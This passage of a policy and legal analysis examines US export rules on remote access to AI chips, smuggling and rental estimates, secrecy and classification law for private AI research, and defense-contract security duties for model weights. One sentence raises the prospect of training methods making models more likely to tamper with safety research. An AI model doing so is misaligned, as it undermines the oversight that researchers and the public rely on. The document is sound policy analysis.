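12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

TMTPost's *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, an article in the Chinese trade press, gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. The number format doesn't change this figure, because the shorter numbers offset the H100's higher speed at 8 bits.

At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. A customer below the threshold therefore cannot train the largest frontier models in any useful time, but it can still train models that need less computing power. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The same work would take 758 H100s about five months. V3 is now far behind the frontier,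 but training methods have improved since its release, so the same rented chips would produce a better model today.

A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten sites. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Ten sites training one model together would probably count as linked, but ten sites running separate copies of a finished model might not. The threshold therefore limits large training runs better than it limits the use of trained models.

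### Recommender systems, old contracts and five more countries

The data-center requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. Training and running generative AI, such as a language model, are not exempt. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, and a customer can train a language model on chips it rented for recommendations. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know something about what its customers run.

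Data centers that served covered customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily seize chips in Johor, but an operator that ignores the deadline might never be able to buy the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rental deals were legal to be contestable, and companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to challenge them.

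The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may tighten chip licensing for that country or put local companies on the Entity List, and the U.S. government may restrict imports from it.

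### A data center in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor, near Singapore, and orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker. It plans to rent them all to a Singapore company whose parent is in Hangzhou, China. Together the chips have about 31.6 million TPP, well over the threshold.

The server maker needs a license to ship to Malaysia in any case, because the buyer has no American parent. It must also find out who will use the chips and who owns that customer, directly or indirectly, so the customer's Singapore address is not enough. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a supplier that deliberately ignores warning signs can be liable. When the server maker applies for the license, BIS considers the planned rental case by case. The operator must also check the customer's ownership, because the duty to apply can pass to it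 once the chips arrive.

The EAR treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, so a later change of either kind can require a new license even if no chip moves. The table covers only cases where the data center has no other customers from the listed countries.

| Situation | Who has to act | License for serving the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips came for a Malaysian bank, and the operator later rents all 2,000 to the Singapore subsidiary | The operator, the chips' owner or whoever else makes the transfer | Yes, before the service starts |
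| The operator rents the subsidiary only 700 chips (11.1 million TPP) | The operator checks ownership and keeps count | No |
| The subsidiary expands from 700 chips to 800 (12.7 million TPP) | The operator | Yes |
| A Chinese company buys a local customer that already rents 2,000 chips | The operator, once it knows | Probably |
| An American cloud company owns the data center | The supplier files monthly reports; the owner checks its customers | Yes, above the threshold, although shipping to Malaysia needs none |

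The fourth row is the hardest to enforce because an operator may not learn that its customer's parent company has changed, and BIS is even less likely to find out.

A real case in Johor resembles the example. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a data center there for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. On 23 November, BIS added both companies and five others to the Entity List, citing the risk of diversion (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). The next day, Malaysia advised its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (CNA, 2026).

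### How many chips got through

The best-documented smuggling cases are small. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 each, that is perhaps 5,000 chips.

Estimates of the whole trade are much larger and much less certain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about a million H100s. *Commerce moves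 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed alone made $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have gone to China. Even if the SemiAnalysis estimate is five times too high, enough chips reached China for several frontier training runs, provided that their owners could gather them in large clusters.

Rental is harder to measure because it was legal and nobody had to report it. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad shortly before the rule came out. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, so this is modest evidence. If the report is right, those companies did not consider the chips available in China an adequate replacement.

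The new rule has already disrupted the rental business. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled by early December. It also reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans. It is too early to tell how much training the rule has prevented.

### Does a shortage of chips delay dangerous models?

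Kimi K3 is the obvious evidence against the controls, since it came close to the American frontier after nearly four years of restrictions, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if the controls worked. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips abroad for all of that time, and some could buy smuggled ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that the rule and new countermeasures by American AI companies threatened tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, that will be better evidence for the controls than anything available now.

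Efficiency gains weaken the controls over time. Suppose controls leave a developer with a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous capability requires today. If better methods triple efficiency every year, the developer reaches that capability in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it takes about 1.3 years. Smuggling and rental shorten the delay further. A developer that gets half the computing power it needs, instead of a tenth, waits less than eight months if efficiency triples every year.

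American developers also benefit from better methods, so efficiency gains need not close the gap between the two countries. But these gains put any given capability within reach of developers with few chips. The controls are therefore better at preserving an American lead than at permanently keeping a specific dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, out of Chinese models. A delay of a year or two would still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to prepare.

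Substitution could weaken the controls more permanently. TMTPost argues that restrictions speed up Chinese investment in domestic chips, but notes that switching is expensive. A developer may need new software, different networks and a separate supply chain, and a new data center may lack power or cooling. These obstacles delay a developer most in the first few years. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training in China and running their finished models abroad. An American rule on foreign data centers would not cover that training, which would depend on domestic, smuggled or licensed chips.

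Licensed chips are a weakness the US government created itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. These chips include Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The policy caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of those to American customers and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorized remote users. Half of American sales could still be a very large number of chips. BIS might refuse most applications, but if it grants many, a Chinese company could lawfully buy at home the computing power it can no longer freely rent in Johor.

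The case for delay is strongest for the biggest training runs, which need tens of thousands of modern chips at one site or at closely linked sites. It is weak for fine-tuning, specialized biology models and anything else that needs no more than 700 rented chips. The restrictions also slow the development of harmless models as much as that of dangerous ones. A license under the new rule depends on who the customer is and how many chips it uses, and the rule does not require anyone to test the resulting model.

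## Classifying or suppressing privately developed research

Chip controls weaken whenever someone finds a training method that needs fewer chips, so officials may want to keep the best methods secret. They usually cannot classify a method that a company developed with its own money. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government.

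Two statutes cover some private work. The Atomic Energy Act applies to nuclear weapons information no matter who produced it, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies to inventions whose owners seek a patent.

### Whose information is it?

The executive order sets three more conditions. An official with classification authority has to make the decision, the information has to fall into one of eight categories, and the official has to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Many AI secrets would meet these conditions, because the categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, but the source of the information is usually the obstacle to classifying it.

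Suppose a developer in California finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The government neither owns the method nor paid for it, so officials would have to argue that they control it. Obama's 2009 order does not define control. Clinton's 1995 order, which it replaced, defined control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, which would exclude a method that originated in a company. BIS can require a license to send the method abroad, but it has similar power over most unpublished technology in the United States, so if that counted as control, the condition would exclude almost nothing.

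Telling the government about the method would probably not change this. If the developer described it during a voluntary review, officials might be able to classify their own report, but the engineers could still publish their work unless they had agreed not to.

The answer is different if the developer invents the method under a Pentagon contract, because the developer is then producing information for the government. A contractor who believes a new result needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A method the company already used in its commercial models would normally stay outside the order. The case is harder if engineers discover a method during contract work and then want to use it in a public product. Much would then depend on the wording of the contract, including any secrecy duties the company accepted.

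Government test results are the easiest to classify. If NSA staff measure how well a private model breaks into networks, the government has produced the results, and they fall under one of the order's categories, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. The NSA's cyber benchmark is already classified. The model itself is not classified, so a company can sell it to millions of people while officials keep their test results secret. The company can still run similar tests and publish the results.

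Officials can also withhold results without classifying them. Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. But the order gives outsiders no right to enforce these limits in court, and only people with authorized access to the information can use its procedure for challenging a classification. A researcher who wanted the NSA's results could sue for them under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges in such cases usually defer to officials on national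 security.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear secrecy has its own statute. In the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, Congress continued the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project and called the protected information Restricted Data, as *Security Classification of Information* recounts. The definition in the eCFR covers all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
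- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category, but it makes no exception for private work. Lawyers often call information that meets the definition "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student working independently.

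The Energy Department's process is more deliberate. Under its rules in the eCFR, only the secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and only in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal any details. The department has seldom used this power. The Federation of American Scientists identified one case as SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers, and the head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other.

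A company's legal position is unclear until the secretary acts. The company could argue that its work is not restricted until it receives a written decision. Officials could answer that Congress wrote "all data" and that a regulation cannot narrow a statute.

### Nuclear secrets in answers and weights

A model that wrote out a workable nuclear bomb design might be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had only combined public sources. Energy Department rules support this reading because they let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the selection or arrangement adds enough value. Criminal liability also requires intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can seek an injunction against anyone about to break the law.

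Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability for such answers. Their view seems right for a detailed new weapon design but too strong for most of what a model can explain about nuclear physics. The department's rules presume that basic science is unclassified, and officials must consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information. Zhang and Henderson also suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help show that it had reason to expect harm. If courts accepted that argument, developers would have an incentive to publish less about the dangers they find.

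Zhang and Henderson distinguish between the weights of open and closed models. If the public can extract nuclear secrets from downloadable weights, the weights, or at least the part that stores the secrets, might be Restricted Data. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers would qualify.

This theory is difficult to apply. Engineers generally cannot identify which weights hold a fact about bomb design. If the whole file were Restricted Data, the developer's uncleared staff and its cloud provider would have been unknowingly handling nuclear secrets since training. The department's rules also require anyone with material that may contain Restricted Data to get an official review before releasing it publicly. Read literally, this covers a developer about to post such weights, although the drafters were probably thinking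 of documents.

A developer cannot easily find out whether its model's answers contain Restricted Data. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether such information in the open literature is accurate, so a weapons scientist cannot informally check the answers. The developer needs a formal arrangement with cleared testers. Anthropic has one with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Zhang and Henderson think private contacts might work for a few large companies, but they want clear thresholds and a public process for smaller ones.

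The Restricted Data category does not cover most of the upstream risks that worry officials. No comparable statute classifies a new pathogen design, a hacking technique or an efficient training method from the moment it is created.

### A patent application and what can follow

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can cover inventions in any field, but officials can use it only after someone files a patent application. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the procedure. For a private invention, it works like this:

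1. The developer applies for a patent, for example on a training method.
2. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publication might harm national security, the commissioner lets the defense agencies inspect the application.
3. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the commissioner must order the developer to keep the invention secret, and must withhold the patent.
4. The order lasts up to a year. The commissioner must renew it each time the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy.

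An order issued in wartime or a declared national emergency can last longer without renewal. The owner may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce or petition the patent office, which passes the petition to the defense agency concerned. In its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the patent office expected only about five petitions a year to lift an order.

The notice also describes three types of order. The least restrictive lets the owner use and share the technical data widely, as long as nobody exports it unlawfully. Another requires the owner to treat classified technical data in the application like any other classified material. The patent office uses the third, a general order, when neither of the others fits.

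Under an older text of the U.S. Code chapter, anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The patent office can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the owner then loses any claim for compensation.

Compensation is available in principle, but the owner cannot apply for it until the patent office says that it would otherwise allow the patent. The agency can then settle the claim. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just, and the owner can sue for the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation seemed "more illusory than real", and *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) repeats that judgment. Owners will also struggle to prove what buyers would have paid for an invention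 they cannot show them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures for recent fiscal years, which end on 30 September. "John Doe" orders are secrecy orders imposed on private inventors.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | "John Doe" orders | Total in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 1 | 6,057 |
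| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 0 | 6,471 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, puts the total number of secrecy orders at 6,543 by fiscal 2025. It counts 18 John Doe orders that year, which cover inventions developed without government backing. Nearly all orders therefore concern work in which the government already had a stake. The counts do not show how many orders involve AI. The government keeps its current list of sensitive subjects secret. The last list it released in readable form, from 1971, included inflatable boats and solar generators, according to Nestor.

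### Why trade secrets escape the act

A developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent, and officials cannot order it to apply. An application has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and a frontier developer has little wish to tell its rivals that much. It can instead protect a training method as a trade secret, by limiting who knows it and making employees sign confidentiality agreements. The act is even less likely to apply to a model's weights, since a patent might protect a way of training a model but not the resulting file of numbers.

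The act also fails when a developer no longer wants secrecy. A company that has never filed for a patent on its method can publish it without breaking the act. An inventor who wants a patent can often publish first and file within a year, and a secrecy order issued after filing would then come too late to keep the invention secret. Nestor argues that the patent reform that took effect in 2013 widened this gap, especially for disclosures abroad.

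The developers most likely to receive an order are therefore those that disclose their inventions to the government by applying for patents. A developer that relies on trade secrets but guards them badly never comes to the patent office's attention.

### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

The First Amendment limits any attempt to close these gaps by forbidding publication. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government sought an injunction to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints and ruled for the newspapers, six to three. The justices did not agree on a test. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, and Justice Byron White stressed that Congress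 had not authorized such an injunction.

Howard Morland, a journalist, used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. When *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article, the Energy Department sued under the Atomic Energy Act. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction later that month. He found that the harm could be grave, direct, immediate and irreparable, and said the case differed vitally from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case because the government could cite a specific statute.

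The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information while the appeal was pending. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October without ruling on the merits (Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the article appeared in November (Middle Tennessee State University, *United States v. Progressive Inc*). The district judge's preliminary decision does not bind other courts, and no higher court has decided whether the government may suppress Restricted Data that a private person worked out independently.

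A paper on a training method would be easier to defend in court than Morland's article, because no statute makes AI methods secret. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider classifying AI research a classic prior restraint, and think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. A paper explains an algorithm to people in ordinary language, so it has a stronger claim to protection than weights, and arguably than the source code in the encryption cases.

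Officials would also have trouble showing direct harm, since a reader of the paper would still need chips, data and months of training. But a hydrogen bomb design also requires nuclear material and factories, and Warren still blocked the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. If Congress had passed a statute and another judge followed that reasoning, the government might win a case over publishing a method that made a dangerous model much faster to build.

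Secrecy orders on private inventors, known as John Doe orders, raise the same constitutional problem. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought them particularly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but knew of none that had reached a court. According to Nestor, such challenges might stay rare because the inventor may not know why officials chose the patent application, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and it can lift the order before a judge decides.

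### Directive 189

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, leaves most academic research open. Officials had worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from journals and conferences, but the directive held that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, except as statutes provide. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

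The directive protects, for example, a university team with a federal grant to study why models deceive their users. An agency that wanted the work kept secret would have to classify it, preferably before it started, rather than ask the team to withhold parts of it. The directive does much less for frontier developers because, like the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research, it does not cover proprietary work, which includes most of their unpublished training methods. The directive is presidential policy, so a president could replace it without Congress, but a new directive could not by itself let the government classify a private company's work.

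### Proposals to classify frontier research

Some people who worry about advanced AI want much stricter secrecy. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that laboratories were failing to protect their most important methods, and expected the core research to move into a secure government project. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks made the less specific argument that the government should treat AI laboratories as strategic national assets, although its author had written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. Mark and Scher identify the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research.

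A law on that model could define certain training methods as restricted from the moment of discovery, whoever made it. The strongest reason for such a law is the risk of theft. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but an employee can carry an idea out in their head. RAND emphasizes in its study of how to protect such insights that most opportunities for theft involve people. It treats compartmentalization, giving each person only the information their work requires, as a core principle. Confidentiality agreements let a company sue an employee who takes a method to a rival, but they do little against a foreign intelligence service.

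The other reason for secrecy is to slow proliferation. If a method cuts the computing power needed for a dangerous capability to a tenth, a customer can do with 700 rented chips what used to take 7,000, and can stay below the threshold in BIS's November rule. Publishing the method would help every developer at once, including those with no interest in safety. Secrecy could delay others from discovering the method, though it would not prevent them from doing so.

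However, the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. In 1946 the government already owned nearly all American work on the bomb, and few civilians needed to know how to build one. Today private companies develop frontier models, and the same training method may improve a hacking model, a translation tool and a program that reads X-rays. Officials would find it hard to write a definition of dangerous methods that did not also cover ordinary computer science. An American law also would not stop Chinese developers from publishing their methods.

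Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers could not repeat a classified experiment and might never learn that a method made models more likely to tamper with safety research. Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise for the NSA's benchmark, in which officials would keep some technical detail secret but publish the standard of evidence and the categories of capability that trigger review. A classification law could include similar public criteria, so that researchers would know which questions were off limits before an official objected.

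Developers would also lose staff. Security clearances are generally open only to American citizens, so foreign researchers would have to leave the classified work. Some might take what they know to a laboratory abroad, which would defeat the purpose of the law. The Federation of American Scientists has complained that existing research security rules already exclude talented people with international ties. RAND notes that higher levels of protection involve trade-offs for an organization. In AI research, separating teams could slow safety work as much as capabilities work.

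The objection about power is harder to fix with better drafting. If only a few executives and cleared officials knew what the best systems could do, Congress, competitors and voters would have to trust them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that a "narrow few" already increasingly decide who may use frontier models, on terms that others cannot see, and warns of exclusion and capture. Classifying research would make these problems worse, because outsiders might not know that a model existed, and companies with cleared staff could use methods that their competitors were forbidden to learn about.

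Congress could deal with theft separately by requiring developers to guard their unpublished methods while leaving them free to publish. Such a law would raise far fewer First Amendment problems and would not have to exclude foreign staff. But it would not stop a developer from publishing a dangerous method.

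## Imposing security through defense contracts and clearances

No federal statute requires every frontier developer to guard its weights and unpublished methods against theft. But a developer that wants classified government work has to accept background checks, inspections and limits on foreign control, and officials need no new law to impose these duties. The duties protect the government's information, however, and mostly do not cover the model the company sells to everyone else.

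### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance is a finding that a company may have access to classified information up to a certain level (confidential, secret or top secret). A company cannot apply for its own clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires that the company be sponsored by a federal agency or an already cleared contractor, and that it need the information for legitimate government work. Officials therefore cannot clear a laboratory just because they worry about its security.

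The company must be organized under American law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It must also fill three posts with cleared employees: a senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, a security officer and someone in charge of countering insider threats. One employee may hold more than one post. Other executives and directors can sometimes stay uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified information. The company needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

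The continuing duties are in 32 C.F.R. part 117, the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). A cleared company has to:

- run a program that gathers and reports signs of insider threats;
- report suspicious contacts with cleared employees, and information that casts doubt on a cleared employee's reliability;
- inspect itself at least once a year, with a written certification from the senior manager;
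- cooperate with government inspectors, who may arrive unannounced and examine any area the company controls.

If a company falls short, officials can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts. They can also revoke the clearance, and the company then has to return or dispose of its classified material.

### Foreign owners

A company seeking a clearance must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form and report later changes. Officials look for any foreign influence over the company that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Foreign shareholding is the obvious source of influence, but foreign loans and income can matter too. The remedy depends on how much influence the investor has.

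| Foreign investor's position | Remedy that may be enough |
|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | The board names the investor in a resolution and certifies that it can keep the investor away from classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but no control | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared American as an outside director |
| Controls the company | A special security agreement, which leaves the owner a minority voice on the board; access to top secret and some other information generally needs a further national-interest finding |

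If a foreign government's investment fund bought 6 percent of a laboratory and gained a board seat, officials might accept a security control agreement. The agreement would have to keep the fund's director away from classified work. It might not stop that director from learning about an unreleased commercial model, because these measures are mainly meant to protect classified information.

### Unclassified defense information

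A clause in many defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, covers sensitive but unclassified military information. Contractors that hold such information must generally meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program.

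A developer's own weights will usually fall outside these rules. The manual's definition of controlled unclassified information excludes anything a company keeps in its own systems unless it came from an agency or was created for one. After a reportable breach, a cleared defense contractor must let Pentagon staff examine its equipment, but only to find out whether thieves took information created by or for the department. If they took only the company's own weights, the Pentagon would have no right under this rule to investigate further.

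### One model in two places

A California developer might install a copy of its model on a secret military network while keeping the same weights in its commercial data centers in Oregon and Texas to serve ordinary customers.

| System, copy or person | Do the security duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The copy on the secret network | Yes, and nobody may move it off the network without approval |
| A version fine-tuned on secret documents | Almost certainly, because its weights may reproduce secrets |
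| Military test data on the company's unclassified servers | The cyber rules apply if the data is controlled and the agreement includes them |
| The original weights in Oregon and Texas | Generally no |
| An engineer who works on the secret network | Yes; the engineer needs a personal clearance, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement |
| A researcher who can copy the original weights | No clearance needed |

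The security duties depend on whose information a system holds, not on what the model can do, so the two copies might be identical files and still be subject to different duties. A spy who wanted the model would therefore have good reason to target the copy in Oregon rather than the one on the military network.

The insider-threat program may not cover the researcher either, because the manual defines an insider as a cleared person with authorized access. The developer could monitor everyone who can reach the weights, but part 117 does not clearly require it. Officials also could not solve the problem by clearing the whole research staff, because a contractor may request clearances only for the minimum number of people it needs and is not allowed to build up a reserve of cleared employees.

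One duty does extend to the commercial sites. A cleared company must promptly tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations. If the developer caught an employee in Oregon copying weights for a foreign government, it would have to report this even if the weights were unclassified. But the duty applies only once the company notices something suspicious.

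Corporate structure can narrow the duties further. Officials assess a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so a laboratory might put its classified work in a small subsidiary. A data center owned by the parent might then not count as one of the cleared company's locations. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award, for example, went to its subsidiary OpenAI Public Sector LLC.

The Pentagon could close much of this gap by refusing to buy a model unless the developer agreed to protect every copy of the weights to a stated standard, including those in Oregon and Texas.

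### The Pentagon agreements of 2025

The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most procurement regulations. The cyber clause does not automatically apply to such agreements, so the Pentagon has to negotiate equivalent terms.

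A lawsuit described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) made public more than 400 pages of contract documents. Four AI companies agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon, for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. The Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats, and they would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and what future models might do. They also agreed to forecast risks and take part in simulated crises.

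These briefings could give officials some of the information that Biden's proposed reporting rule would have required from every large developer. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. The Intercept's account mentions no duty to protect the weights of commercial models, but the government had heavily redacted many of the documents.

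The agreements expanded in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted the models on classified networks. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted follow-up deals. OpenAI's amended contract, dated 27 February, lets its engineers work alongside military commands and has a "System Oversight" section that the government fully redacted. Anthropic would not sign unless the contract kept its existing usage limits, and the dispute ended in Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

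On 1 May the Pentagon announced a wider set of classified-network deals with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

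Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its classified networks. Emil Michael, its research and engineering chief, said on 10 September that the transition was about 90 percent complete and that he expected it to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 31 August, the Pentagon had added Grok and ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil portal for everyday staff use, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

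### New rules from Congress

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must write the framework into its procurement rules and CMMC, so that it binds contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

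Section 1513 addresses the problem of stolen weights much more directly than the older rules do. Its definition of covered technology includes model weights, training data and source code, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*. ARI, which lobbied for the provision, lists theft, tampering, workforce risks and incident reporting among the subjects the framework must cover. The Pentagon must also consider the danger of slowing progress and, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits.

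The framework's effect will depend largely on which copies of a model's weights it covers. If it covers every copy the contractor keeps, it could protect the data centers in Oregon and Texas. If it covers only those on systems that serve the Pentagon, a thief could still steal the same weights from a commercial server.

Contractors do not have to follow the framework until the Pentagon finishes it and writes it into the procurement rules or their contracts. There was no public sign of a finished version by early December 2026. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* predicts strict requirements and compares them with earlier campaigns to remove risky technology from defense suppliers.

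Section 1512 of the same act concerns the Pentagon's own AI security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives a deadline of 180 days, which fell on 16 June 2026, for a department-wide policy and a deadline of 31 August for a report to Congress. The report must identify gaps and recommend any further powers the department needs, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The report could therefore lead to duties for developers, though the section itself creates none.

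### What it would take to stop a capable state

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state hacking agencies.
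- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the company of one of the report's co-authors.

Ordinary defense contracts require much less than SL5. The 110 requirements for unclassified information are a baseline. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote a separate, tougher set to defend against advanced attackers, but only the highest CMMC level draws on it. A cleared copy of a model on an isolated network is much better protected, but a developer could not serve millions of customers from a secret military network or easily run its daily research there.

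Secure systems can also slow work down. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents. That is one person's estimate, and missing features may explain more of the difference than security does. But even a much smaller slowdown would give a laboratory a strong reason to resist security requirements.

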